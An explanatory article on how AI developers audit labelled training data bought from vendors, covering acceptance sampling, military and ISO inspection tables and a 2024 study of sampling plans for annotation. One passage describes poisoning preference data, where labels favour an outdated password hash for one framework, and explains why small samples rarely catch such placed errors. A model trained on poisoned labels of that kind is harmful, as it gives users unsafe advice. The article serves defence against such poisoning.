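# How AI developers check the labelled data they buy: acceptance sampling, hidden test items and independent re-annotation

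## What a delivered batch is and how a buyer can check it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained in stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. During post-training, its developer shapes how it behaves, using material that people have written or judged for the purpose, such as worked solutions, verdicts on which of two answers is better, and tasks with a way to score them. Developers make some of this material themselves and buy much of the rest from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage the people who produce it.

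A purchase can hold far more items than the buyer's own specialists have time to read, so the buyer checks a sample to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The US military faced the same problem with equipment in the 1940s, and the statistical methods it used also apply, with some adjustment, to labelled data. They work well for detecting careless work but less well for detecting deliberately wrong labels.

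### What developers buy

The simplest labelled data to buy is the preference comparison. A worker reads a prompt and two answers from a model and records which answer is better, often on a graded scale. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that an early scale for Claude had eight points and no tie, and that almost everyone reduces the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The developer then fits a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would pick, and trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

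A demonstration is a worked example for the model to imitate. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how one is made, based on the experience of a friend who wrote mathematical data for Outlier, a platform of the vendor Scale AI. The worker poses a question with a single final answer, and a model tries to reason its way there. If the reasoning fails, the worker marks the first wrong line and writes the correct step, and the model tries again from that point. A fully sound solution typically takes up to three or four corrections.

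For work with no single right answer, vendors sell rubrics, which are expert-written lists of conditions that a good result must meet. Some tasks need forty or fifty conditions and a few need more than a hundred, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade.

Vendors now also sell whole tasks with automatic checkers. Barber and Denain, who drew on 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, define a task as a prompt plus a grader, which may be a program or another model that scores the attempt. The task usually comes with an environment, the software in which the model acts. In one of Huxiu's simpler examples, the model enters a few invoices into an expenses system, and the checker compares amounts and dates. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a more elaborate task, with a working copy of PowerPoint and a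 rubric, written with help from consultants and designers, for judging slides. The model attempts each task many times, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The copied software may have bugs, or the rubric may reward the wrong behaviour. A fault in a grader probably does more harm than one bad comparison, since it can distort the score of every attempt at that task.

### From the vendor to the training run

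The buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, a long document of priorities and corner cases that tells workers what counts as a good label. The vendor then hands out the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists on short contracts who evaluate, correct or write data through the vendor's platform. Some platforms add their own check. For example, on circe's friend's projects, other mathematicians had to approve every question and its answer before it went further.

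Vendors deliver preference data weekly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a six-week contract as typical. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improve the model. The schedule is tight because the answers being compared should come from a recent version of the model in training, and the data goes stale if the buyer cannot quickly feed it into an existing training pipeline, so a check that takes a month is of little use.

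*Llama 2* (2023) lists 14 weekly batches that Meta bought, with more than a million comparisons in total. The later batches were generally larger than the early ones. As the model improved, its two answers to a prompt became more alike and workers found it harder to choose the better one, so a vendor's good record on early batches is weak evidence about later ones.

Developers check deliveries at what Huxiu calls an internal quality gate, which they run themselves even when vendors find the experts and tasks. Huxiu's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026) reports that in the Chinese market an order may go through repeated acceptance checks, and the buyer can reduce or cancel it if deliveries fall short. According to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), some buyers there also run an ablation for each vendor, testing what its data adds to the model, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help.

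An ablation shows whether the data helps on the skills that the buyer measures, but it gives little information about any single label. If a few items teach the model to misbehave on one rare kind of request, and no test contains that request, the scores can still rise. To find those items, the buyer has to look at the data itself.

### Batch, defect and two kinds of error

Suppose a vendor sends 1,000 preference comparisons, all made under one set of instructions, and the buyer will either take the whole delivery into training or send the whole of it back. Those 1,000 items are a batch, or a lot in the older language of manufacturing. (Machine-learning engineers also use "batch" for the group of examples that a model processes in one training step, which is a different thing.)

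A defect is an item whose label is wrong by the buyer's own standard. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a worker prefers a longer reply that adds a date and mentions the Eiffel Tower to one that just says "Paris". That label is a defect if the buyer's instructions ask for brevity, but not if they ask for helpful detail. The preferred reply doesn't have to be true. Lambert points out in the textbook that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so a label can be correct even when both replies are wrong. The checker therefore has to judge the choice between the replies.

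An ordinary error is a defect caused by carelessness, haste or misunderstanding. Suppose a prompt asks what year the Suez Canal opened. One answer is "1869". The other is two confident paragraphs on the canal's history that give 1859, the year digging began, and the worker picks it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, among common sources of error in preference data, workers choosing a fluent wrong answer or a longer answer that only looks more helpful.

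A placed error is a wrong label that someone has deliberately chosen to change what the model learns. For example, some prompts in the same 1,000 might ask how to store users' passwords in a program. For each prompt, one answer recommends a slow, salted hash, which is the sound method, and the other recommends a fast, outdated hash that an attacker can break. If a worker, or someone else with access to the file, wants the model to give bad advice to users of a particular web framework, they could make the label favour the outdated hash whenever a prompt mentions that framework. This is a form of data poisoning, which means adding or altering training items to change a model's behaviour.

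Seen alone, one of these password labels looks just like a mistake by a worker who knows little about security. Ordinary and deliberately placed errors differ in where they come from, which the label itself may not show. Some cases fall in between, such as a worker who pastes in text from a chatbot. That worker is cheating, but to save time and not to influence the model's later behaviour, so the resulting mistakes count as ordinary.

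### Three checks

When a batch arrives, the buyer can judge it from a random sample before training on it. The buyer's own experts, or people hired for the purpose, mark each sampled item correct or incorrect and count the defects. If the count is at or below a number the buyer fixed beforehand, the whole batch passes. Otherwise the whole batch fails, and the vendor may have to label it again. Statisticians call this acceptance sampling. Manufacturers' tables tie the permitted count to an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate that the buyer will tolerate over a series of batches. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method for labelled data because inspection is expensive. In *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training research agents with synthetic tasks, ten annotators audited 100 tasks of one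 type, and a single task could take more than an hour because it might contain over 100 rubric conditions and 2,000 lines of checking code.

Hidden gold items, which have known answers and look like any other item in the queue, test the worker. The vendor's platform, or a buyer with access to it, mixes a few into each person's work and scores them while the labelling is still going on. CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company, built a quality system on them. Many preference comparisons have no known answer, however, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) names the lack of ground truth as a basic problem for checking preference data. One substitute is to show people the same item twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends putting at least 20 other items in between, and calculates that five workers with 2,000 items each would have to make 500 extra judgments at a repetition rate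 of 5 percent. Repeats expose workers who click at random, but they cannot reveal an item on which nobody has a stable opinion, and a worker who gives the same wrong answer twice looks reliable.

Buyers can act on failed checks while the data is still being collected. During the large preference collection in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers and their vendor used attention tests, asked workers to justify 28 percent of their choices in writing, and removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. Removing a worker does not by itself discard or correct the labels they have already delivered.

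In independent re-annotation, trusted raters, people whose judgment the buyer relies on, label some of the delivered items again without seeing the vendor's answers, and the buyer compares the two sets of labels. This usually happens after delivery, and a buyer may repeat it long after training if a model starts to behave oddly. In a cheaper variant, reviewers see the existing label and judge whether it is right. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports an audit of this kind on a research corpus rather than a vendor's delivery. Two people independently reviewed each of 400 records and agreed with each other 99.25 percent of the time, and 390 of the quality judgments were accepted. This is reassuring, but both reviewers could see the original label and its supporting reasons, and a plausible reason can lead a reviewer to accept a doubtful label they might not have chosen themselves. Klie and colleagues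 also point to datasets that have high agreement but a noticeable share of errors. When a trusted rater and a worker disagree about a comparison, somebody still has to decide whether the worker was wrong or the comparison had no clear answer.

In practice the checks overlap. A buyer who draws a random sample needs someone to judge the items, and re-annotation is a careful way to do that.

### Drawing the sample

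Suppose that 20 labels in the batch of 1,000 comparisons are wrong, but the buyer does not know this. The buyer numbers the items and has a computer pick 50 different numbers at random. This is called sampling without replacement because a picked item does not go back into the pool, so nobody inspects it twice.

If a buyer randomly samples 50 items from a batch of 1,000, each item has a 5 percent chance of being chosen. If 20 items in the batch are labelled wrongly, the buyer should expect about one error in the sample, because 5 percent of 20 is 1.

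"About one" is an average over many possible samples, and the single sample that the buyer draws may look different. It will contain no errors at all about 35 percent of the time, exactly one about 38 percent, two about 19 percent, and three or more about 7 percent. A buyer who insisted on a spotless sample would still accept this batch roughly one time in three. (Putting each item back after inspection would raise the 35 percent only to 36. The gap widens when the sample is a large part of the batch, which is why Klie and colleagues use the exact calculation.)

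Because a computer draws the sample at random, the chance of finding errors does not depend on how they arose. Twenty careless errors turn up as often as twenty deliberate ones, provided that nobody can predict or influence the draw. The unit the buyer samples does matter. If one conversation yields six comparisons, the six tend to be right or wrong together, so it is safer to sample whole conversations. Klie and colleagues give similar advice for sentences and images.

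### A rate and a fixed number

Careless workers make mistakes at about the same rate in a large batch as in a small one. If a vendor with a 2 percent error rate delivers 50,000 comparisons instead of its usual 1,000, using the same workers and instructions, the number of wrong labels rises from 20 to 1,000. A random sample of 50 still contains one wrong label on average. For this kind of error, a buyer can therefore learn a good deal about a very large delivery from a modest sample.

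Someone who deliberately plants errors may plant more in a larger batch, but experiments from 2025 suggest that the number needed to change a model can stay small as the training data grows. Twenty planted labels make up 2 percent of a batch of 1,000 comparisons, but only 0.04 percent of a batch of 50,000. A random sample of 50 from the larger batch has about one chance in fifty of including any of them.

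An inspector who draws a placed label must also recognise that it is wrong. The detection probability of a check is the chance that it turns up at least one defect of a given kind and that the inspector recognises it. An inspector who sees one of the password comparisons may not know enough about hashing to object. One who does object will mark a single defect, and if the rule allows one or two, the batch is accepted with the other nineteen still in it. The pattern of the same framework and the same bad method appears only when someone compares several of these items, and a sample of 50 from a large batch will almost never contain several.

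## The military inspection tables and the acceptance quality limit

Choosing to check 50 items and allow one or two errors is a guess. A buyer can get better-founded numbers from tables that the US Army first published in 1942. Manufacturers still use the tables, in an edition from January 2026. The buyer looks up the batch size and the tolerable error rate to find a sampling plan, which gives the number of items to check (n) and the number of defects to allow (c).

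### From Bell Laboratories to ISO 2859-1

Before the Second World War, manufacturers usually inspected every item or a fixed share of each batch, often 10 percent. A fixed share protects the buyer unevenly. Ten percent of a batch of 200 is 20 items, and if 2 percent of the batch is defective, those 20 will contain no defects about 65 percent of the time. Ten percent of a batch of 100,000 is 10,000 items, far more than are needed to detect the same defect rate. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, calculated sample sizes from probability instead. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study for the Pentagon, dates the first use of their plans to the 1920s, inside Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system. CQE Academy, a training site for quality engineers, dates the method to the 1930s.

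Military inspectors also used to check every item, which is slow for most equipment and impossible for ammunition, since testing a bullet means firing it. The Army's 1942 tables let them check a sample instead. The Army arranged the tables by acceptance quality limit, or AQL, and designed them so that a supplier whose batches were better than that limit would rarely have one rejected. Richter and Lorber report that the military received better products with far fewer inspectors.

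The US Department of Defense issued the tables as a standard, MIL-STD-105, in 1950. A working group from Canada, Britain and the United States rewrote them as revision D, the department's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963). "By attributes" means that the inspector marks each item as good or defective, as a checker does with a label. The International Organization for Standardization adopted an international version, ISO 2859, in 1974. The department published the last American military revision, E, under the same title in 1989.

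The current international edition is the third, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1:2026), which replaced the 1999 edition. It adds a procedure that lets a buyer skip inspecting randomly chosen batches from a supplier with a long good record. American companies mostly use ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, a civilian counterpart of the military standard. Fortini (2026) writes in *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* that the basic tables are the same in the military, ISO and ANSI/ASQ standards. But ISO changed some pairs of acceptance and rejection numbers in 1999, according to Quality Magazine, so a contract should name the standard that applies.

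Inspecting labels is close to the intended use of these tables. The 1963 edition listed "data or records" among the things a buyer could inspect with them, and the 2026 edition still does.

### Looking up a plan for 100,000 labels

Suppose a vendor delivers 100,000 labels. In the military procedure, as described by NIST, the US government's measurement institute, the buyer chooses the acceptance quality limit (AQL) and the inspection level before consulting any tables.

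This buyer sets the AQL at 1.0 percent. The tables include only certain values, such as 0.65, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 percent, each roughly one and a half times the one before.

The inspection level sets the sample size for a batch of a given size. Level II is the default. Level I uses a smaller sample and level III a larger one, and larger samples distinguish good batches from bad more reliably. Four special levels exist for items that are very expensive to inspect, and the lowest never requires a sample of more than eight. Graded tasks are slow to audit, so a sample that small could save a buyer time, but a plan that checks eight tasks and allows no defects will still accept a batch with 10 percent faulty tasks about 43 percent of the time.

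The buyer also has to decide what counts as one batch. The Department of Defense asked for each batch to contain units of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. If an experienced team made 60,000 of the labels and new recruits made the other 40,000, the buyer should treat them as two batches, because in a combined sample the experienced team's good results could hide poor work by the recruits.

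The batch in this example has 100,000 labels, all made by one team. In the table of batch sizes, it falls in the row for 35,001 to 150,000. Under level II, that row gives the code letter N, which stands for a sample of 500. (Level I would give the letter L and 200 items, and level III the letter P and 800.) The buyer then turns to the table for normal inspection with a single sample and finds the row for N and the column for 1.0 percent. They meet at an acceptance number of 10 and a rejection number of 11, so the batch passes if the checkers find 10 or fewer wrong labels in the sample and fails if they find 11 or more. This plan is written as n = 500, c = 10.

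For the 1,000 preference comparisons in the earlier example, the same procedure gives the letter J, a sample of 80 and an acceptance number of 2. A batch a hundred times larger needs only about six times as many checks. It gets the extra checks mainly because a wrong decision about 100,000 labels does more harm than one about 1,000.

Buyers can often decide with less work by sampling in stages. For a batch of 5,000 at the same AQL, CQE Academy gives a single-stage plan that checks 200 items and accepts up to five defects. In the two-stage version, the inspector checks 125 items, accepts on two defects or fewer and rejects on five or more. With three or four, the inspector checks another 125 and accepts if the total is at most six. Very good and very bad batches usually need only the first stage. Some plans take this further by deciding after every item whether to accept, reject or continue,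 and Klie and colleagues tested one on labelled data.

### The operating characteristic curve

A plan's operating characteristic curve gives the probability that it accepts a batch, plotted against the batch's true defect rate. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains exactly d wrong ones is close to

e^(−μ) × μ^d / d!, where μ = n × p

This is the Poisson formula, which the military tables use for samples larger than 80. μ is the expected number of wrong labels in the sample. The probability of acceptance is the sum of the formula's values from d = 0 to d = c.

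A buyer might check a sample of 500 and accept the batch if it has 10 or fewer errors. A batch with a 1 percent error rate would then pass about 99 percent of the time. At 2 percent it would pass about 58 percent of the time, and at 3 percent about 12 percent.

On a graph, the chance of acceptance starts at 100 percent for a batch with no errors and stays nearly flat until the error rate reaches 1 percent. It then falls to 86 percent at an error rate of 1.5 percent, drops steeply between 2 and 3 percent, and is close to zero by 4 percent. A perfect test would accept every batch with an error rate below 1 percent and refuse every batch above it, but that would require checking all 100,000 labels without a mistake.

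The curve shows two kinds of risk. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good batch, which here is a little over 1 percent for a vendor exactly at the AQL. The consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one, and it depends on what the buyer counts as bad. For a batch with 3 percent errors it is 12 percent. Checking more labels, or forgiving fewer errors, changes both:

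| Plan for 100,000 labels, AQL 1.0% | Accepted at 1% errors | Accepted at 2% | Accepted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I: check 200, allow 5 | 98% | 79% | 45% |
| Level II: check 500, allow 10 | 99% | 58% | 12% |
| Level II, tightened: check 500, allow 8 | 93% | 33% | 4% |
| Level III: check 800, allow 14 | 98% | 37% | 2% |

These figures assume that the checker is always right, which is a poor assumption when the checker is a person judging answers rather than a gauge measuring bolts. Suppose a checker misses a fifth of the wrong labels and marks one correct label in a hundred as wrong. A batch with a true error rate of 1 percent then appears to have a rate of 1.8 percent, and the plan accepts it about 71 percent of the time instead of 99. Before blaming the vendor for a failed batch, the buyer should have someone recheck the labels the checker marked wrong.

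### Switching between normal, tightened and reduced inspection

The tables' designers were willing to let a plan accept a batch with 2 percent defective items more than half the time because they expected the buyer to respond to a vendor's record over many batches. CQE Academy warns that many companies use the tables without the switching rules, and that these companies are not inspecting to the standard.

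The buyer starts with normal inspection. If two batches out of any five in a row fail, the buyer moves to tightened inspection, which here keeps the sample at 500 and lowers the acceptance number from 10 to 8. The buyer returns to normal inspection after accepting five batches in a row. Only a batch's first inspection counts for these rules, so a rejected batch still counts as a failure if the vendor re-examines it and sends it back.

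Under the 1989 rule, if five batches fail during tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches on the basis of samples until the vendor has corrected the cause of the errors. The 1963 edition recommended stopping after ten consecutive batches under tightened inspection.

After ten accepted batches in a row, with few enough defects in total and production running steadily, the buyer may move to reduced inspection. In the 1989 tables, that means checking 200 labels instead of 500. The buyer accepts the batch if there are five or fewer errors and rejects it if there are eight or more. With six or seven, the buyer accepts the batch but returns to normal inspection for the next one.

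Suppose a vendor's labels are wrong 2 percent of the time, twice the AQL. Under normal inspection about 42 percent of its batches fail, so there is roughly a 69 percent chance that at least two of the first five will. Under tightened inspection two batches in three fail, so five will almost certainly fail before five pass in a row. On average, the buyer stops sampling after about a dozen batches, counting from the first delivery.

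A factory that ships a batch every day gets through a dozen in about two weeks. A typical six-week contract for preference data would end before the switching rules had taken full effect, and it could never reach reduced inspection. Even Meta's 14 weekly batches for Llama 2 would only just have been enough. The switching rules therefore protect a buyer of labels much less than their designers intended, unless the buyer carries a vendor's record over from one contract to the next. That is reasonable if the vendor uses the same people and instructions, because ISO intends the scheme for a series of batches from one producer using one production process.

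### What an AQL does not promise

The AQL describes an average over a series of batches and does not limit the defects in any one batch. The AQL of 1.0 percent corresponds to 1,000 wrong labels per batch, but under the 500-label plan a batch with 2,000 wrong labels passes more than half the time, and a batch with 3,000 passes one time in eight.

A vendor whose defect rate is exactly at the acceptance quality limit (AQL) can still have batches rejected. The Department of Defense noted in 1963 that acceptance at the AQL is generally more likely with large samples than with small ones. The smallest plan for an AQL of 1.0 percent checks 13 items and allows no defects, so a vendor with a true defect rate of 1 percent will have about one batch in eight rejected. A vendor who wants its batches to pass reliably should aim for a defect rate well below the AQL.

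The 1963 edition states that naming an AQL gives a supplier no right to knowingly deliver a defective item. The buyer can also refuse any defective item that an inspector finds, even when the batch passes. If the checkers find seven wrong labels in an accepted batch, the buyer should still correct or drop them.

In the military editions, AQL stood for "acceptable quality level", which made it easier to mistake for a standard of good work. The later ANSI/ASQ and ISO editions changed the name to "acceptance quality limit".

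The plan limits the average error rate in the data that reaches training if, whenever a batch fails, somebody checks all 100,000 labels and corrects every wrong one. A vendor with very few errors then delivers good data anyway, and a vendor with many errors has most of its batches fully corrected. The worst case lies between the two, and the average error rate cannot exceed about 1.3 percent over the long run, whatever the vendor does. Engineers call this figure the average outgoing quality limit. It no longer holds if the buyer sends a failed batch back and the vendor resubmits it after minor corrections.

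A buyer judging a single delivery should ignore the AQL and start from the defect rate it most wants to reject. The 1989 edition includes tables that list the defect rate at which each plan accepts a batch only 10 percent of the time, or only 5 percent. For the plan that checks 500 labels and allows up to 10 errors, the 10 percent point is a defect rate of about 3.1 percent. If that is too high, the buyer can use level III, which lowers it to about 2.5 percent but requires 300 more checks.

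### Why the Pentagon cancelled its own standard

By the mid-1980s, American manufacturers were losing customers to Japanese firms that made fewer defective products and spent less on scrap and repair. They turned to W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who argued that companies should stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. Inspection finds a bad item after someone has paid to make it, and does nothing to prevent the next one. Deming wanted managers to study the process that produced the defects and change it. For a buyer of labels, that could mean rewriting an ambiguous instruction that a thousand workers are misreading. This would improve every later batch, whereas rejecting a batch deals only with the labels already made.

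Deming also made a more technical objection in *Out of the Crisis* (1982). Suppose the process is perfectly stable and each label has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. A buyer who knows p then learns nothing about the other 99,500 labels by checking a sample of 500. Leaving a label unchecked has an expected cost of p times the damage one wrong label does. If that is less than the price of checking a label, the buyer should check none, and if it is more, the buyer should check them all, so it never pays to sample in order to decide on the batch. If a check costs $2 and a wrong label does $50 of harm, the break-even error rate is 4 percent.

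Deming's argument is sound, but it depends on a stable error rate, and labelling work is rarely stable. Vendors take on new workers between batches, and comparisons get harder as the model improves. When error rates differ from batch to batch, a sample does help a buyer estimate how many of the unchecked labels are wrong. Buyers also seldom know the error rate, p, or the harm one wrong label does at the start of a contract, and they learn p by sampling. Deming is still right that a buyer who rejects batches without finding out why they were bad will probably go on receiving bad batches.

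The Pentagon objected to AQLs partly because a plan that accepted up to three defects in a sample gave Congress and the public the impression that the military would knowingly pay for defective equipment, and partly because industry came to expect some leniency. In October 1986 it told its specification writers to remove AQLs, and it then allowed only plans that reject a batch if the sample contains any defects. Richter and Lorber describe the result as costly, because officials who had used the old tables for almost 40 years had little guidance on the new plans, and many contractors and government inspectors fell back on checking every item.

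The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1995), a notice dated 27 February, cancelled MIL-STD-105E and referred future buyers to the civilian Z1.4. Z1.4 contains the same basic tables, and the department had found no error in their arithmetic. Fortini traces the cancellation to a wider federal policy that told agencies to prefer standards written by outside bodies over their own.

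A year later, the Department of Defense published *DoD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), or MIL-STD-1916, which encourages suppliers to submit evidence that they control their production process instead of relying on prescribed sampling. Its sampling plans accept a lot only if the sample contains no defects, and Quality Digest's *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* describes them as an interim measure for suppliers who cannot yet show that control. According to Nimonik's *Whatever happened to MIL-STD-105?*, a 2001 notice recommended only MIL-STD-1916, which contains nothing like the detailed tables of the old standard. A 2008 notice allowed either MIL-STD-1916 or Z1.4, and that is still the official advice.

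### Accepting only on zero defects

Zero-defect plans are simple to explain, and a buyer who uses one never accepts a batch after seeing faults in it. They suit parts that a good factory makes with a few defects per million. Labels have more errors because people disagree, misread and get tired, and an error rate of 1 percent or more is normal even in careful work. The *RSI-Prime* reviewers, who could see the original labels, still did not accept 2.5 percent of the quality judgments.

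If a buyer checks 500 labels and allows no errors, a batch with a 1 percent error rate passes about 0.7 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of its batches, the vendor would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Almost every vendor would fail this rule almost every week, so it would not help the buyer distinguish good vendors from bad ones. It could also push the buyer's checkers to excuse doubtful labels, since a single error would cause the whole batch to be rejected.

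A defender of zero acceptance can reply that the sample should be smaller. If the buyer checks only 70 labels and allows no errors, a batch with 3 percent errors passes about 12 percent of the time. That is the same as under the plan that allows 10 errors in 500 labels, with 430 fewer checks, which suits a buyer worried only about bad batches. However, a batch with 1 percent errors passes only half the time, and each failure means relabelling or a dispute for the vendor. With a tight weekly schedule, the buyer would also get data late or not at all.

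The military standard sorts defects into critical ones, which could endanger people or stop major equipment from doing its job, major ones, which make an item fail or much less useful, and minor ones. A buyer can set a separate limit for each class, so a limit of zero can apply to critical defects alone. For labels, a formatting slip might be minor and a preference for a fluent wrong answer major. A preference for an answer that recommends an outdated password hash could be critical, because a model that learned from it might give users dangerous advice. The buyer could check one sample of 500 and accept the batch with up to 10 major errors, but reject it if there was a single critical one.

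The 1963 edition went further for critical defects. The buyer could require the supplier to inspect every unit for them, and could reject the batch as soon as one was found. This was because a batch can contain critical defects even when the sample has none. If someone has placed 20 of those password labels among the 100,000, a sample of 500 will contain at least one of them only about 10 percent of the time. Even with zero acceptance and a checker who recognises the fault, the batch therefore passes about nine times in ten. The AQL tables cannot do much about this, because their designers worked with percentages and did not intend them for AQLs below 0.01 percent. Twenty labels in 100,000 are 0.02 percent, which is close to that limit, and twenty in a million are 0.002 percent, which is far below it. Nuclear inspectors, who look for a fixed amount of missing material, set their sample sizes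 differently.

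## Acceptance sampling applied to labelled data: the 2024 Apple and TU Darmstadt study

A buyer who uses the military tables picks a batch size and an AQL, and takes whatever risks the resulting plan carries. The buyer can instead set the risks first and calculate the smallest sample that keeps to them. Klie and colleagues, from Apple and the Technical University of Darmstadt, worked out how to do this for labelled data and released a Python package that calculates the plans. They believed they were the first to study acceptance sampling for data annotation.

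### Estimating a rate or judging a batch

People who check labels usually estimate an error rate. For example, they might read 100 random labels out of 1,000, find five wrong and report 5 percent. A different 100 labels might have given 3 or 8 percent, so a careful checker also reports a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the sample.

For five errors in 100 checks, the exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives an interval for the true error rate from just under 2 percent to about 11 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be five or more errors in 2.5 percent of samples, and if it were at the upper end, there would be five or fewer in 2.5 percent of samples. Over many samples, at least 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

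Klie and colleagues put the margin of error at about 4 percentage points for 100 checks and 2.75 points for 200 checks when the true error rate is 5 percent. When the true rate is 10 percent, the margins are 5.5 and 3.75 points. A buyer who accepts 2 percent errors but not 5 percent therefore learns little from 100 checks.

Acceptance sampling, though, doesn't require an accurate estimate of a batch's error rate, because the buyer only needs to decide whether to accept the batch. A batch with an estimated error rate of 12 percent should go back to the vendor whether the true rate is 10 or 14 percent.

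### The hypergeometric model

Suppose a batch of N labels contains K wrong ones, and the buyer checks n different labels at random. The chance that exactly d of them are wrong is

C(K, d) × C(N − K, n − d) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the samples that contain d of the wrong labels and n − d of the correct ones, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

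The binomial distribution is easier to work with, but it assumes that the buyer puts each label back before drawing the next, which can make its results badly misleading when the batch is small. Suppose 30 labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and the buyer checks 428 and accepts the batch if no more than eight of those are wrong. The exact formula gives a 5 percent chance of acceptance, while the binomial formula gives 10 percent. The results differ because a sample of 43 percent of the batch is likely to contain close to 43 percent of the errors, and the binomial formula doesn't account for this.

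A buyer who relied on the binomial shortcut would check more items than necessary. The formula requires more than 700 checks to bring the chance of accepting that batch down to 5 percent while still passing 99 percent of batches with 1 percent errors. Klie and colleagues recommend the shortcut only when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch, which for their settings means batches of more than about 5,000 items.

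### Finding the smallest plan

The buyer chooses an acceptable error rate, p_a, and an unacceptable one, p_r, along with a producer's risk, α, and a consumer's risk, β. If X is the number of errors in the sample, a plan (n, c) has to satisfy two conditions:

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α when the batch's error rate is p_a

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β when the batch's error rate is p_r

A batch at the acceptable rate must nearly always pass, and a batch at the unacceptable rate must rarely pass. Statisticians call the range between the two rates the indifference zone, where the buyer is willing to have a batch either pass or fail.

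The study's strict setting has an acceptable error rate of 1 percent, an unacceptable error rate of 3 percent, a producer's risk of 1 percent and a consumer's risk of 10 percent. A computer searches for a sample size, starting by allowing no errors in the sample. For a batch of 1,000, the buyer could check only one label, because checking more would reject a batch with 1 percent errors more than 1 percent of the time. But rejecting a batch with 3 percent errors 90 percent of the time would take at least 73 checks. No sample size meets both conditions, so the computer allows one error, then two, and so on until some sample size works.

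Klie and colleagues report a plan of 428 checks with up to eight errors allowed. This is stricter than the 10 percent risk stated in the paper requires, since it accepts a batch with 3 percent errors only 5 percent of the time. At a 10 percent risk, the search gives a smaller plan of 360 checks with up to seven errors allowed.

The relaxed setting has error rates of 2 and 5 percent and risks of 5 and 20 percent. The paper prints a sample of 425 for this setting, again with eight errors allowed. That plan would reject about half of all batches with an acceptable 2 percent error rate. A plan with 245 checks would reject fewer than 4 percent of them, so 425 is almost certainly 245 with two digits swapped. The relaxed plans for larger batches, which use 278 and 305 checks, also fit 245 much better. As in the strict setting, the corrected plan matches half the printed consumer's risk.

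| Batch of 1,000 | Plan in the paper | Smallest plan at the printed risks | Smallest plan at half the printed consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | n = 428, c = 8 | n = 360, c = 7 | n = 428, c = 8 |
| Relaxed | n = 425, c = 8 | n = 175, c = 6 | n = 245, c = 8 |

The military plan for the same batch, 80 checks with two errors allowed, takes far less work, but it accepts a batch with 3 percent errors about 57 percent of the time. A buyer judging only one delivery can't rely on the switching rules to catch a poor vendor later, so it needs several times as many checks.

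### Stopping early

The single sampling plan always takes 428 checks. The study's strict double sampling plan has up to two rounds. The buyer first checks 298 labels, accepts the batch if four or fewer are wrong and rejects it if 12 or more are. If the number of errors is between those limits, the buyer checks another 298 labels and accepts the batch if the total is at most 11. A batch with 1 percent errors needs about 340 checks on average. A batch with 2 percent errors needs about 520, more than the single plan, because it usually goes to the second round. The buyer can avoid some of these checks by stopping the second round as soon as the total reaches 12 errors, which engineers call curtailment.

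Sequential sampling, which allows a decision after every label, uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1947. In the simple version for large batches, the buyer tracks how many times more likely the results so far are at an error rate of 3 percent than at 1 percent. This ratio starts at 1. Each wrong label multiplies it by 3, because a wrong label is three times as likely at the higher rate, and each correct label multiplies it by 97/99, or about 0.98.

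With a producer's risk of 1 percent and a consumer's risk of 5 percent, the buyer rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 95 and accepts it when the ratio falls to about 0.05. Accepting the batch takes 147 correct labels in a row, and each wrong label adds about 54 to the number of correct ones needed. Five wrong labels among the first 51 are enough to reject it.

If the true rate is near 2 percent, the ratio can stay between the two limits for a long time, and the buyer might have to check the entire batch. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend stopping once the buyer has checked as many labels as the single sampling plan requires, then applying that plan's limit on errors. The method also works best when one person checks labels in random order. If ten experts work at once, some labels will be half checked when the buyer reaches a decision.

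### Results on two datasets

Klie and colleagues tested the plans on two public datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. CoNLL 2003 marks the names of people, places and organisations in text, and 217 of its 3,380 sentences contain an error, a rate of 6.42 percent. IMDB labels film reviews as positive or negative, and 499 of its 24,799 labels are wrong, or 2.01 percent. Klie's team simulated 1,000 inspections for each method and recorded the average number of checks.

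| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 803 to 1,389 | 288 to 443 | 992 to 1,993 | 260 to 501 |
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

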